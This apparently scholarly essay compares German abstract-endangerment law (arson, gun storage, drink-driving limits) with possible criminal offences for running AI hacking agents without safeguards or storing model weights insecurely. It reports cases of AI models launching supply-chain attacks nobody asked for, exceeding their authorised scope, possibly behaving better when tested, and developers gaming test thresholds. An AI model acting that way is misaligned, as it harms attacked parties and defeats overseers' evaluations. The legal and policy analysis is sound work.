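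None of these studies is an experiment. A state that passes a storage law may also be running safety campaigns, or its residents may be giving up guns for other reasons, and statistical adjustment can remove only some of the effect of these other factors. Still, the results are mostly consistent, and it is reasonable to believe the laws save some lives. For anyone drafting an offence, the most interesting finding is the difference between negligence and recklessness. It suggests that by leaving negligence out of no. 7a, Germany may have excluded the cases where a criminal penalty would do most good, though Germany also licenses owners, which many American states do not.

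### What these offences punish

Graul (1991), in *Abstrakte Gefährdungsdelikte und Präsumtionen im Strafrecht*, begins with the puzzle that people consider abstract endangerment offences both especially just, because guilt does not depend on luck, and especially unjust, because they apply even when the conduct was completely harmless in the circumstances. Theorists disagree about what the offender has done wrong in such harmless cases.

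A useful test case is an arsonist more careful than the one in the bungalow. He owns a one-room hut where he sometimes lives. He searches it, locks the door, sets it alight and stands guard until the fire is out, so nobody could have been hurt.

The nineteenth-century jurist Karl Binding would have convicted a man who burned a dwelling for disobeying the law against it. This account is simple, but it makes every breach the same kind of wrong, so it cannot explain why arson under section 306a carries a minimum of one year in prison while drunk driving under section 316 carries a maximum of one year. The difference must depend on something about the danger.

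Other writers have held that the law presumes the danger. Graul traces this view back to a Prussian court in 1858, and it survives in everyday explanations. *Table of fines*, a private guide to German traffic penalties, says the legislator assumes that a driver who exceeds the alcohol limits is a danger to others. If the presumption is conclusive, the arsonist is convicted on the basis of a danger that everyone knows did not exist, and if he may rebut it, he should be acquitted.

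Graul objects to the rebuttable version on constitutional grounds. On this theory danger is part of the offence, so the state ought to prove it, and any doubt ought to benefit the defendant. A rebuttable presumption either reverses that rule or restricts how the judge may assess the evidence. She does think it sensible to spare people whose conduct was harmless. But the exemption has to stand outside the definition of the offence, and it should apply only when the harmlessness is proven, so doubt about the danger would not be enough.

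Under the prevailing view in Germany, danger is the legislature's reason for passing the law, and a court need not find it in the individual case. Burning homes kills people often enough to justify a ban without exceptions, so even an arsonist who takes care to endanger no one is guilty. Peter Cramer proposed a variant that would acquit him because it requires at least some probability of a concrete danger in the particular case. Fissell describes the American counterpart to the prevailing view, which treats drunk driving as a "proxy crime". The conduct stands in for the risk it usually creates, so a driver with an unusually high tolerance for alcohol is still guilty. Supporters of deterrence accept this because the rule reduces harm overall.

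Fissell objects that this view assumes the legislature judges risk better than the individual does. Irrelevant considerations often enter political debates about crime, and a legislature may share the failings that make people distrust individual judgment. He wants the legislature's superior judgment demonstrated for each statute. That is easy for drunk driving, since alcohol impairs the judgment the driver would rely on. It would be harder for AI, where the company usually knows much more about its model than the legislature does, although it also has a financial interest in believing that the model is safe.

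On the remaining account, the offender's wrong is carelessness about danger, because he did something that can kill without making sure that it would not. Some German writers call this a breach of a duty to take care, while the American retributivists Fissell discusses call such people arrogant or selfish. On this account the careful arsonist is innocent, or at least innocent of endangering life, but the man in the bungalow is guilty because he relied on his family staying away.

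The carelessness view explains the 1975 exception very well, and also why the BGH refused to apply it in 2013. But the BGH's official position is that whether the arsonist checked makes no difference, which fits the prevailing view and not the carelessness view. German courts have kept the exception available for about fifty years without applying it, probably because no arsonist in the cases before them was careful enough to qualify.

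The same choice would arise for AI. A company that ran its hacking agent without safeguards could defend itself by proving that this particular run was safe if the wrong lies in carelessness, but not if it lies in general danger. Even if the defence were available, the 1975 conditions would be very hard to meet on the open internet, because nobody can take it in at a glance. A company that left the agent running overnight would be in the same position as the man who walked away from the bungalow.

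### Suitability offences

German law has a category between abstract and concrete endangerment called the suitability offence (*Eignungsdelikt*). The conduct must be of a kind that can cause harm, but no one needs to have been in danger. For example, section 325 of the Criminal Code, on air pollution, applies to someone who, while operating a plant and in breach of duties under administrative law, changes the air in a way "suited" to damaging people's health, animals, plants or valuable property outside the plant.

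Suppose a factory releases a toxic gas without permission and the wind carries it over an empty moor. An abstract offence would require proof only of the unauthorised release. A concrete offence would also require proof that someone nearly breathed in the gas, so the prosecution would fail because nobody was on the moor. Section 325 lies between the two and requires an expert to testify that this gas, in this quantity, could have made people outside the factory ill.

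It is hard to decide which circumstances the court should take into account. If it includes the wind and the empty moor, the gas could not have hurt anyone and the offence becomes a concrete one. If it considers only the type of gas, a harmless whiff would be enough and the offence becomes abstract. The rule suggested for near misses also works here. The court holds fixed what the defendant did and varies what he left to chance. It would therefore hold fixed the gas, the quantity and the height of the chimney, which the factory chose, and vary the wind and who was out walking. Graul classes suitability offences as a type of abstract endangerment, which is right in the sense that there need be no victim, but proving them requires much more evidence than proving an offence under section 316.

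### Drafting the rule for an AI agent

In the running example, the company stores its weights badly at stage 2 and runs the hacking agent on the internet with its safeguards off at stage 3. An abstract rule could cover both:

> It is an offence to store the weights of a listed AI system without the prescribed protection, or to run such a system with access to outside networks while a required safeguard is missing or switched off.

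A suitability rule would replace the lists with a description of what could happen:

> It is an offence to store an AI system's weights in a way that would let an unauthorised person obtain a usable copy, or to run an AI system without adequate safeguards, if the system could then kill or seriously injure people or shut down an essential service.

They would treat a number of cases differently.

| Case | Abstract rule | Suitability rule |
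|---|---|---|
| A listed hacking agent runs online with a required safeguard off, but does nothing harmful | Guilty | Guilty if tests show what it could have done |
| The same agent, with the safeguard off, can reach only a read-only weather service | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| An unlisted model proves to be an expert hacker and runs online without safeguards | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Every required safeguard is on, but the agent easily gets around them | Not guilty | Guilty if the court finds them inadequate |
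| A listed model's weights are on a poorly protected server that nobody has attacked | Guilty | Guilty if an intruder could have copied them |
| The weights lack the prescribed encryption but are on a disconnected machine in a guarded vault | Guilty | Probably not guilty |

The abstract rule is much easier to enforce, because an inspector needs only the list, the company's settings and its logs. The company can also check in advance whether it is complying. The reference to outside networks limits the rule as "in traffic" limits section 316, leaving companies free to test a dangerous model in a closed environment. (An environment from which the agent can escape is not closed, though a company that reasonably believed it was might have a defence based on fault.) The list is the rule's weakness, because somebody has to decide which systems belong on it, and a new model may be dangerous for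 months before it is added. A company can also comply fully with a checklist of safeguards that no longer works.

The suitability rule is better targeted but would be hard to apply. A court would need to know what this agent could have done with these tools and permissions, which again means running it many times in copies of real networks. Experts would disagree about how often it must succeed. An agent that disrupts a simulated hospital once in 10,000 runs is capable of doing so, but most people would hesitate to call the company criminal unless it planned to run the agent that many times. The defence might produce tests in which the agent did no harm, and the prosecution would answer that the testers had not tried hard enough. The rule would therefore give little guidance to a company deciding whether to switch an agent on.

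A sensible law would include both kinds of offence and grade them as German law grades arson. Breaking the abstract rule would carry a fairly modest penalty. Proof that the run could have killed someone would increase it, and proof that a particular patient nearly died, at stage 4, would increase it again. The prosecution would not have to win the argument about tests to secure a conviction, but the most serious penalties would still require evidence of serious danger.

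### Weights as the thing in storage

Gun storage law is a fairly good model for stage 2. In both cases the owner may lawfully have the dangerous thing, and a regulator can specify how the owner must secure it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, describes five security levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one intended to withstand the most capable states. A legislature could require a higher level as a model's abilities increase. The ruling on keys applies here too, because passwords and administrator accounts that open the store of weights need as much protection as the weights do.

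The comparison fails mainly because weights, unlike a gun, can be stolen by copying, which leaves the company's own set in place. The German phrase about a gun "going missing" would not cover this, so an AI statute would have to refer to copying. It would also have to require records of who opened or transferred the files, since otherwise the company might never discover the theft and could not report it.

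No one can reliably undo the theft of model weights either. Recovering a stolen gun ends the danger from that gun, but police who seize a thief's computer with the weights on it cannot be sure that he did not send a copy to someone else first. For the same reason, correcting unsafe storage is worth less when it involves weights. A gun owner who finds his cabinet open but nothing missing can lock it and stop worrying, while a company that discovers a server has been open for a month may never know whether anyone copied the weights.

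In other respects a gun is more dangerous. A child can fire one immediately, while the largest models need expensive hardware and people who know how to run them. That rules out most casual thieves, but not the foreign intelligence services and well-funded criminals most likely to do serious damage. The American figures on child-access laws are therefore a poor guide to what an offence of failing to secure model weights would achieve. Those laws work by keeping guns from children in the same house, which a cheap lock often does, whereas a professional attacker would look for a way around the lock.

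Under section 52(3) no. 7a of German weapons law, the offence of unsafe gun storage requires proof that the poor security caused a danger of theft. For the most capable AI models, an abstract storage offence that doesn't require this proof is preferable, because a leak of the weights may be permanent. The offence should include negligence, since a company that forgets to close a server exposes the weights as much as one that leaves it open on purpose. A storage rule would still not cover a company that deliberately publishes its weights for anyone to download. An AI statute would need a separate rule on release, just as German weapons law treats handing a gun to an unauthorised person as a separate crime in no. 7.

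## Setting the limit: blood alcohol and AI capability tests

The abstract rule for AI agents needs a way to choose which systems go on its list. Traffic law has dealt with a similar problem, because alcohol affects some people more than others and a police officer at the roadside cannot know how a driver would have reacted if a child had run into the road. German courts therefore treat every driver of a motor vehicle as unfit to drive at a blood alcohol level of 1.1 per mille (1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood) or more. They based this limit on crash statistics, driving trials and an estimate of how far off a laboratory measurement might be.

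### Crash risk at different alcohol levels

Researchers usually measure the risk by comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who did not. Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, did this in Virginia Beach over 20 months. They took samples from more than 3,000 drivers at crash scenes. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and recruited drivers travelling in the same direction, about 6,000 in all. Without this matching, they might have mistaken the effect of darkness or a bad junction for the effect of alcohol.

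After adjusting for age and gender, they found that drivers with a breath alcohol level of .05 in American units (roughly 0.5 per mille) were 2.07 times as likely to crash as sober drivers. At .08, they were 3.93 times as likely. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk Study*, a summary from the American road safety agency NHTSA, gives a figure of 12 at .15. As the alcohol level triples from .05 to .15, the risk of a crash therefore rises nearly sixfold.

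The figures also depend on which crashes researchers count, and *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk* counts only fatal ones. Among drivers who tested negative for marijuana, the odds of a fatal crash were 2.66 times a sober driver's at blood alcohol levels from .01 to .07, and 58 times at .08 or above. The higher group includes people who were extremely drunk, so 58 is not the risk at .08 itself. Still, a legislature that mainly wants to prevent deaths has more reason to be strict than one that also counts minor crashes.

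A country that sets a limit is deciding how much extra risk to accept, since none of these figures shows a point at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous.

### Three German limits

Germany sets three blood alcohol thresholds, which the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains in *Grenzwerte für Alkohol und andere Rauschmittel bezüglich verschiedener Verkehrsarten* (2024).

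| Blood alcohol | What else the authorities must prove | Consequence for a car driver |
|---|---|---|
| From about 0.3 per mille | Signs that alcohol made the driver unfit | Crime under section 316 |
| From 0.5 per mille | Nothing | Regulatory offence |
| From 1.1 per mille | Nothing | Crime under section 316 |

Between 0.3 and 1.1, a court weighs the alcohol level together with other evidence, such as slurred speech or weaving. The closer the level is to 1.1, the less other evidence the court needs. *Absolute und Relative Fahrunsicherheet* objects that sober people also drive too fast and miss bends, and that no court can find out how a particular driver would have driven sober.

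The 0.5 limit avoids that argument because reaching it is enough for a milder penalty. *Promille limits* (2014), from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), lists a fine of 500 euros and a one-month driving ban for a first offence, rising to 1,500 euros and three months for a third. The evidence can also be simpler, since the BGH (2001) allowed authorities to use readings from approved breath-testing devices without deducting anything for error, whereas a criminal conviction under section 316 at 1.1 requires a blood test.

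New drivers and those under 21 may not drink at all before driving. The legislature chose not to set a numerical limit for them, partly because a number might tempt young people to drink up to it and then go over. Any AI threshold would create the same temptation, because a developer could tune a model to score just below the line on the official test without making it much less dangerous.

### How the court reached 1.1

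Section 316 sets no blood alcohol limit. The German limit of 1.1 per mille is a rule for proving that a driver was unfit. The BGH adopted it in June 1990, and the law journal Neue Justiz (1990) printed the court's reasons. In Polish law, as of 2016, the limit was part of the crime itself, because driving with more than 0.5 per mille was a criminal offence.

The previous limit, from 1966, was 1.3. Experts from the Federal Health Office had concluded that every driver becomes unfit somewhere between 1.0 and 1.1. The court gave defendants the benefit of the doubt, started from 1.1, and added 0.2 for measurement error.

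In 1990 the court lowered the starting point, or base value, to 1.0. The experts had hesitated in 1966 because of one set of statistics, which put the risk of a fatal accident at about three times a sober driver's for blood alcohol levels between 0.6 and 0.7, and about six times for levels between 1.0 and 1.1. The court accepted these figures, but held that deciding where on the scale unfitness begins was an evaluation judges could make for themselves. It gave particular weight to driving trials because they test the whole task of driving, while laboratory tests measure attention, reactions or eyesight separately. It also noted that traffic had become denser and faster since 1966, so the same impairment was now more dangerous.

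Krüger, in *Absolute Fahruntüchtigkeit bei 1,0 Promille*, called the base value wrongly set, and the court cited him for the view that unfitness should already be assumed at 0.7 or 0.8.

The court then worked out the margin. In a 1988 exercise, laboratories had analysed comparable samples to measure their errors. The largest error was 0.048 per mille for one pair of methods, 0.047 for another and 0.022 for the third. The court took 0.05 as the worst case and doubled it, because some laboratories had not taken part and the samples were serum instead of whole blood. Adding this 0.1 to the base value gives a limit of 1.1. According to Neue Justiz, a laboratory must certify that it has passed such a comparison. Courts were to apply a limit of 1.15 to a laboratory's results until it had the chance to take part in one.

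A case from Cottbus shows how the limit applies to a driver who only just reaches it. Police stopped him in a routine check, and the judgment recorded nothing about how he had been driving. The laboratory measured his blood alcohol four times and got 1.03, 1.11, 1.13 and 1.13, an average of exactly 1.10. He argued that the readings varied too much to be reliable. The BGH (1999) ruled that such results can support a conviction if the highest and lowest differ by no more than a tenth of the average and the laboratory has passed its comparison tests. It saw no point in calculating the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, because four or five readings cannot show how precise a laboratory is.

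In a 1957 case, a brewery representative claimed to be fit to drive at 1.92 because he had drunk about 25 glasses of beer a day for ten years. The BGH held that no such claim could succeed. Yet the 1966 experts estimated that 99.879% of drivers between 1.0 and 1.1 are unfit. *Absolute und Relative Fahrunsicherheit* infers that about one in 740 is still safe (the percentage actually gives one in 826), and contrasts this with a rape case in which the BGH thought a DNA probability of 99.986% was too low to convict on its own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a DNA match has to identify one man in a large population, whereas the driver's identity is not in doubt. But it shows that a court using a fixed limit accepts a small number of mistaken convictions, and that it helps to know roughly how many.

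### Do fixed limits save lives?

Most of the evidence comes from places that lowered an existing limit. Fell and Scherer (2017) pooled international studies and estimated that lowering the limit to .05 or less reduces fatal alcohol-related crashes by about 11%. Utah moved from .08 to .05 at the end of 2018. An official American evaluation found that Utah's rate of fatal crashes was 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, compared with a fall of 5.6% in the rest of the country. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one state in one year.

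Scotland also lowered its limit to .05, in December 2014, while England and Wales kept .08. Haghpanahan and colleagues compared them in the *Lancet* in 2019 and found no reduction in Scottish road accidents. They suggested that the police had not enforced the new limit strongly enough. This is plausible, since a driver who never expects a breath test has little reason to care whether the limit is .08 or .05. So a lower limit probably saves lives where people expect to be caught. An AI threshold would likewise need regular inspections, because a company might otherwise run a listed model for months without anyone checking its settings.

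### What ten test runs can prove

An AI version of the driving trial already exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which tests the whole task as a driving trial does. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May it reported that a later version had completed it in 6 of 10.

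These scores suggest success rates of 30% and 60%, but ten runs is a small sample. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. If *p* is the share of successful runs, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the range are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

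For 3 out of 10, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 out of 10, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

The ranges overlap too much for a court to treat the scores as proof that the later version was better. Even if both versions succeeded about half the time, their scores would differ by three or more runs in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

Suppose a statute lists every model that can complete the attack in at least 25% of runs. The earlier version scored above that, but its true rate could easily be lower, and a criminal court should give the company the benefit of the doubt. The later version would be listed, because the bottom of its range is above 25%. A stricter court might follow the German experts of 1966, who multiplied their standard error by three. Setting *z* to 3 lowers the bottom of the ranges to about 7% and 21%, so neither version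 would be proven to be over the limit. More runs would help, but a score close to the limit requires many. A model that kept succeeding 30% of the time would need nearly 300 runs before the bottom of its 95% range rose above 25%.

A lower limit would be easier to set, and makes sense because an attacker can try more than once. If a model succeeds 11% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 44% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. The real chance could be lower, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders. With a limit of 10%, 3 successes out of 10 would be just enough to show at the 95% level that a model exceeds it.

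The Wilson interval covers only chance variation between runs, not faults in the test, which can distort every run in the same direction. The result is too low if the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time, and too high if a real company would have noticed the attack and shut the model out. In the Cottbus case, the BGH relied on the laboratory's record in comparison tests instead of trying to judge its precision from four readings. Similarly, several institutes could test the same model on copies of the same network. If one institute reported 3 out of 10 and another 9 out of 10, a court would know that the calculated range was too narrow.

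### How often a model attacks without being asked

The company at stage 3 of the running example may have given its agent a harmless task, so a court would need evidence of propensity as well as capability.

In September 2026 the UK institute published a result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had tested before release. It ran the tests in simulation, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra launched supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the victims rely on.

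A percentage alone does not show how certain a result is. For example, 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol would produce these percentages. The 95% ranges would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which is enough to show a real difference.

But that difference would not necessarily be one of propensity, because Sol may be worse at attacking. Suppose that, when told to carry out the attack, Sol succeeded one time in five and Astra succeeded every time. Sol's 6.3% would then mean that it tried about as often as Astra but usually failed. To separate propensity from ability, testers should run each model again with an explicit instruction to attack and compare the results.

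A defence lawyer would also say that Astra may have detected that the targets were not real. Shooting people in a video game does not show that someone is violent. A prosecutor could reply that a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, so the true rate might be higher. Toxicologists have never had this problem, because testing blood does not change how much alcohol was in it. The best solution is probably to compare the test results with logs of the same model's ordinary work.

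The 29.2% figure comes from testing Astra without its classifiers, so it is weak evidence about the product that most customers use. It is more relevant to an offence of running a model with its safeguards off, because the test was run in that condition. In such a case, it would be useful evidence that the safeguards mattered if the company had given its agent similar tools and a similar task.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A statute would have to replace "reliably" with a number, and a strict limit would take many runs to test. If a company sees no violation in 1,000 runs, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000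 violations in a million runs.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic define their capability thresholds mostly in words. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

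OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, and began releasing it two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Reaching Critical, the highest threshold, therefore changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, which makes the threshold more like a rule about safeguards than a strict AI red line.

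Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known types of weapon, and Anthropic responds to it by using classifiers to block dangerous requests and by protecting the model's weights. CB-2 covers novel weapons and requires stronger protection. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. A reasonable expert could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Crossing CB-2 would not necessarily stop development either. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

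The problem is that the regulated company chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The state, not the alcohol industry, sets the limit for drunk driving. Ignoring the companies' own tests would be wasteful, but a criminal court would need a threshold set by the state and results from testers whose income does not depend on the model's release.

However, a legislature should copy one of the companies' practices, which is to apply stricter rules when they are uncertain what a model can do. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber without waiting for proof. In August it said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter controls. The German margin for error works in the opposite direction, since the BGH added 0.1 so that uncertainty would protect the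 driver.

Both are right for their purpose. A company loses relatively little if it has to use safeguards for a model that turns out to be harmless, so the duty to use them could depend on the top of the range. A criminal conviction can mean prison, so it should depend on the bottom. The Mythos Preview that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs had a range of 11% to 60%. If the limit were again 25%, that range would be enough for a regulator to order safeguards, but not to punish the company for having run the model without them before the order. If the company then ignored the order, prosecutors could charge it with breaching the order without having to prove the model's exact success rate.

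### Setting a number without a crash curve

Nobody can produce figures for AI equivalent to those from Virginia Beach, because there have been too few serious accidents to compare the accident risk of models with different test scores. This lack of data matters less than it may seem, since the BGH relied mainly on driving trials. But the judges knew what ordinary traffic demands of a driver and could tell whether a trial resembled it, whereas there is less agreement about what an AI agent would encounter in an average hospital network.

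Researchers could start with smaller incidents. For each case in which an agent entered a system without permission, they could pick two runs in which other agents worked on a similar task without incident, and check whether the offending models had scored higher on the official test. The study would need the companies' logs, including those of uneventful runs. It might work well for minor intrusions, but it would be much less informative about disasters that have never happened, which might follow a different pattern.

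Legislators have weaker evidence for setting drug limits than for setting alcohol limits. *Problematik der Beweiswürdigung bei drogenbedingter Fahrunsicherheit* describes a strained search for a drug limit to match the 1.1 for alcohol. Lacey and colleagues adjusted for alcohol, age, gender and ethnicity and found that drivers who tested positive for THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, were no more likely to crash. This does not prove that driving while stoned is safe, because a positive test does not measure impairment. A Deutscher Bundestag text amending the Road Traffic Act nevertheless sets a limit of 3.5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood serum, with a regulatory fine of up to 3,000 euros. Until there is better evidence about AI accidents, an AI test score alone should likewise justify no more than a fine.

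A limit is also valid only for the activity that researchers tested. German courts generally use about 1.6 per mille for cyclists, yet in trials in Düsseldorf some people above that level made fewer errors than the average sober rider. When a court in Oldenburg applied the 1.1 limit to the driver of a horse-drawn carriage, a BGH judge objected that the research concerned motor vehicles. By the same logic, a model's score in a simulated office network would not show that it could shut down a power station. A statute would need a separate test for each kind of harm it covers.

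AI tests also go out of date much faster. The limit for car drivers has stayed at 1.1 since 1990, and that much alcohol impairs a driver about as much now as it did then. The reported score on the UK institute's attack simulation doubled in about a month. Once most models succeed in every run, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Developers may also train their models on tasks like those in the test, which raises the score without an equal gain in real ability.

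Parliament should therefore define the danger in the statute and let an independent agency choose the test, publish the limit and replace both when necessary. Prosecutors could charge a company only under the list in force when it ran the model. If the agency listed a model that a company was already running, the company would also need a short period to add safeguards, much as the BGH gave laboratories time to pass their comparison tests.

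## Is it fair to punish conduct that harmed no one?

Under the abstract rule for AI agents, a court can convict somebody whose conduct was safe. Suppose a researcher rents a server to test how well a listed hacking agent can attack it. She switches off a required safeguard, because the agent would otherwise refuse, and sets up a firewall that lets the agent reach only that server. The firewall holds, and she has tested it thoroughly and knows that nobody is in danger. She is still guilty, because the agent is on the list, has access to an outside network and lacks a required safeguard.

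Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive because it covers harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. Whether the researcher has a fair complaint depends on what entitles the state to punish anyone.

### Two harm principles

The usual starting point is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Duff and Marshall point out that Mill gave two versions of it in one paragraph. In the first, the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In the second, the conduct the state deters must itself be likely to harm somebody. Later writers, including the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, shifted between the two.

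Duff and Marshall call the first version the Harm Prevention Principle and the second the Harmful Conduct Principle. They think each gives a good reason to make something a crime, though other considerations may outweigh it. The researcher's run was harmless, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her. The Harm Prevention Principle might, if a rule without exceptions deters careless people who would otherwise do damage.

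The Harmful Conduct Principle covers people who create a direct and unjustified risk, as well as those who cause injury. It also covers the driver on the blind corner, who gambles that the road is empty. But it does not cover everyone who drives above a fixed alcohol limit. Many of these drivers are impaired. Others are fit to drive but don't know it, so they are gambling too. A few know that they are fit, perhaps because they have taken tests. Duff and Marshall think it misleading to say that a driver in this last group commits "abstract endangerment", as if that were a weaker form of endangerment, because she endangers no one. The researcher is in the same position as this driver.

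A legislature could try to make the principle cover the fit driver by presuming that everyone over the limit is unfit to drive. Duff and Marshall reply that it would have to let her rebut the presumption, and that she would succeed. Stretching the principle to cover any increase in risk does not help either. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), gives the example of people who drop out of school, who may be more likely to harm others than those who finish. The stretched principle would allow the state to punish them for dropping out.

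### Breaking a rule that protects other people

Duff and Marshall therefore justify fixed limits in a second way, starting with regulation. The state wants fewer deaths on the roads. If it merely urged drivers to take care, some would ignore it, and the conscientious ones would still not know how much they could drink. If it published recommendations, many drivers would overrate their skill and decide the advice was for other people. So it sets a binding limit. At this stage it has not condemned anyone. It has to show that the limit reduces harm and that the burden is reasonable, even for people who would have driven safely without it.

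The criminal law applies only when somebody breaks the limit. Duff and Marshall argue that citizens have a duty to obey a well-designed rule of this kind, so a driver who breaks it wrongs her fellow citizens, and that wrong gives the state a reason to punish her. They acknowledge that if she knows she is fit to drive, the state must justify her obedience by the need for a general rule to make sure that others drive safely, rather than by any need to make her own driving safe.

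This reasoning may look circular, since the conduct becomes wrong only because the law forbids it. Duff and Marshall reply that the regulation makes the conduct wrong and the decision to punish comes afterwards, at least logically, even if one statute does both. Their argument would not let a government turn any rule it liked into a crime, because it covers only rules that serve the common good without imposing unreasonable burdens. It also leaves open whether some other response would be better than a conviction.

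The second route is fairly persuasive when applied to AI. Companies disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and a common rule would settle the question. The burden on the researcher is light if she can move her target server onto a closed network and run the same experiment there. If the rule made her work impossible, she would have a much weaker duty to obey it.

The same reasoning limits how severely a court may punish. Duff and Marshall hold that a court sentencing a driver for breaking an alcohol limit should not assume that the driver was impaired unless somebody has proved it. By that standard, it is hard to defend a minimum of one year in prison for the arsonist who searches his hut and stands guard over the fire, or a long sentence for the researcher.

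### Husak's five conditions

Husak is less willing to let the state punish one person to keep others safe. He thinks it may punish a person only as she herself deserves, and he proposes five conditions for offences that do not require harm. He takes them from the law on attempt, solicitation and conspiracy, and extends them more tentatively to simpler offences such as possession and drunk driving. An offence might meet all five and still be unjustified. Each condition can be tried on the rule for agents, although Husak was not writing about AI.

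The first is that a legislature may ban risking a result only if it could also ban causing that result on purpose. John Kaplan, an American legal scholar, defended drug laws partly because he thought drugs make people lazy. Husak answers that deliberate laziness is not a crime, so the state cannot punish people for risking it. The agent rule passes this test because deliberately shutting down a hospital is a crime, but a red line against systems that might make their users lazy would fail.

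Husak also requires a high degree of culpability for the eventual harm. Attempt normally requires that the defendant meant to commit the crime. Husak leaves open whether knowing about a risk, or consciously ignoring it, could be enough for other offences. But he objects that drunk-driving law convicts people who were not even negligent about causing an accident. Requiring purpose would defeat almost every prosecution of an AI company, for the same reason that the law of attempt would, whereas requiring at least negligence would avoid that problem and still protect the researcher.

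The third condition is that the conduct must make the harm more likely, and the legislature needs evidence of this where common sense doesn't settle the question. Husak says the relevant figure in debates about drugs is the share of drug users who commit crimes, though people often cite the share of criminals who use drugs. For AI, the equivalent is the share of runs without safeguards that end in an intrusion. Husak adds that risk is rarely spread evenly, so a defendant should have the chance to show that her own act did not increase it.

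Fourth, the conduct must be close enough to the harm. Somebody who orders a disguise for a robbery has not yet done enough to deserve punishment, and somebody who gets drunk in a bar may still take a taxi instead of driving. A law against getting drunk there would treat customers as less than responsible adults. Training a powerful model is like drinking in the bar, because the company can still add safeguards before it runs the model. Once it puts the model online as an agent without safeguards, the company has much less opportunity to prevent harm.

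The last condition, which Husak endorses more cautiously, excuses people who turn back before causing harm. A person should not be guilty of possessing an illegal weapon if he took it to hand it to the police, or of littering if he picks up his rubbish. A company that noticed the missing safeguard and stopped the agent in time would also not be guilty, which would give companies a good reason to stop. This excuse should not apply once a thief has copied the weights.

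Husak disagrees with Duff and Marshall about the driver who knows that she is fit to drive, and about the researcher. On his view, punishing either of them sacrifices her for the benefit of others. Duff and Marshall would say that she deserves some censure for refusing her share of a burden that protects everybody. Their answer is better where obeying is easy, as it is for a driver who can take a bus. It becomes less convincing as obeying gets more difficult, and for some safety research obeying could be very hard.

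### Blame for what other people do

If a thief misuses badly stored model weights, the harm is what the legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch calls remote. Duff and Marshall explain that he distinguishes three kinds of remote harm. The first is abstract danger, such as that of driving over the limit. The second depends on someone else's later choice, such as the thief's. The third builds up from many small contributions, as when a whole town throws rubbish into a river, although one household's rubbish would hurt nobody.

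Von Hirsch questions whether it is fair to attribute harm to one person when a second person later causes it. One answer, which he developed with A. P. Simester, is that it depends on whether the first person was in some way a party to what the second did. *Prohibiting Remote Harms* (Ten Voorde, 2014) gives the example of someone who urges another person to commit a crime and so allies herself with it. A car dealer, by contrast, is not to blame for a customer's accident, because cars have an ordinary legitimate use.

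By this test, a company that stores its model weights carelessly has no part in their theft, because it never wanted them stolen. One reply, suggested by Duff and Marshall, is that citizens may have a duty to consider how their conduct could help others do harm. But people would disagree about how far that duty extends, so a sensible legislature would write specific storage rules. Those rules would again cover some owners who were perfectly safe, so the second route would be needed to justify them.

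Von Hirsch's worry has less force when a company runs an agent itself. The agent may do something nobody asked for, but no responsible person has made a choice between the company's decision to run it and what it does. Duff and Marshall note that it is harder to shift the blame onto someone who intervenes but is not responsible, such as a young child. No court can at present hold an AI agent to account, so in this respect AI agents are closer to the child than to the thief.

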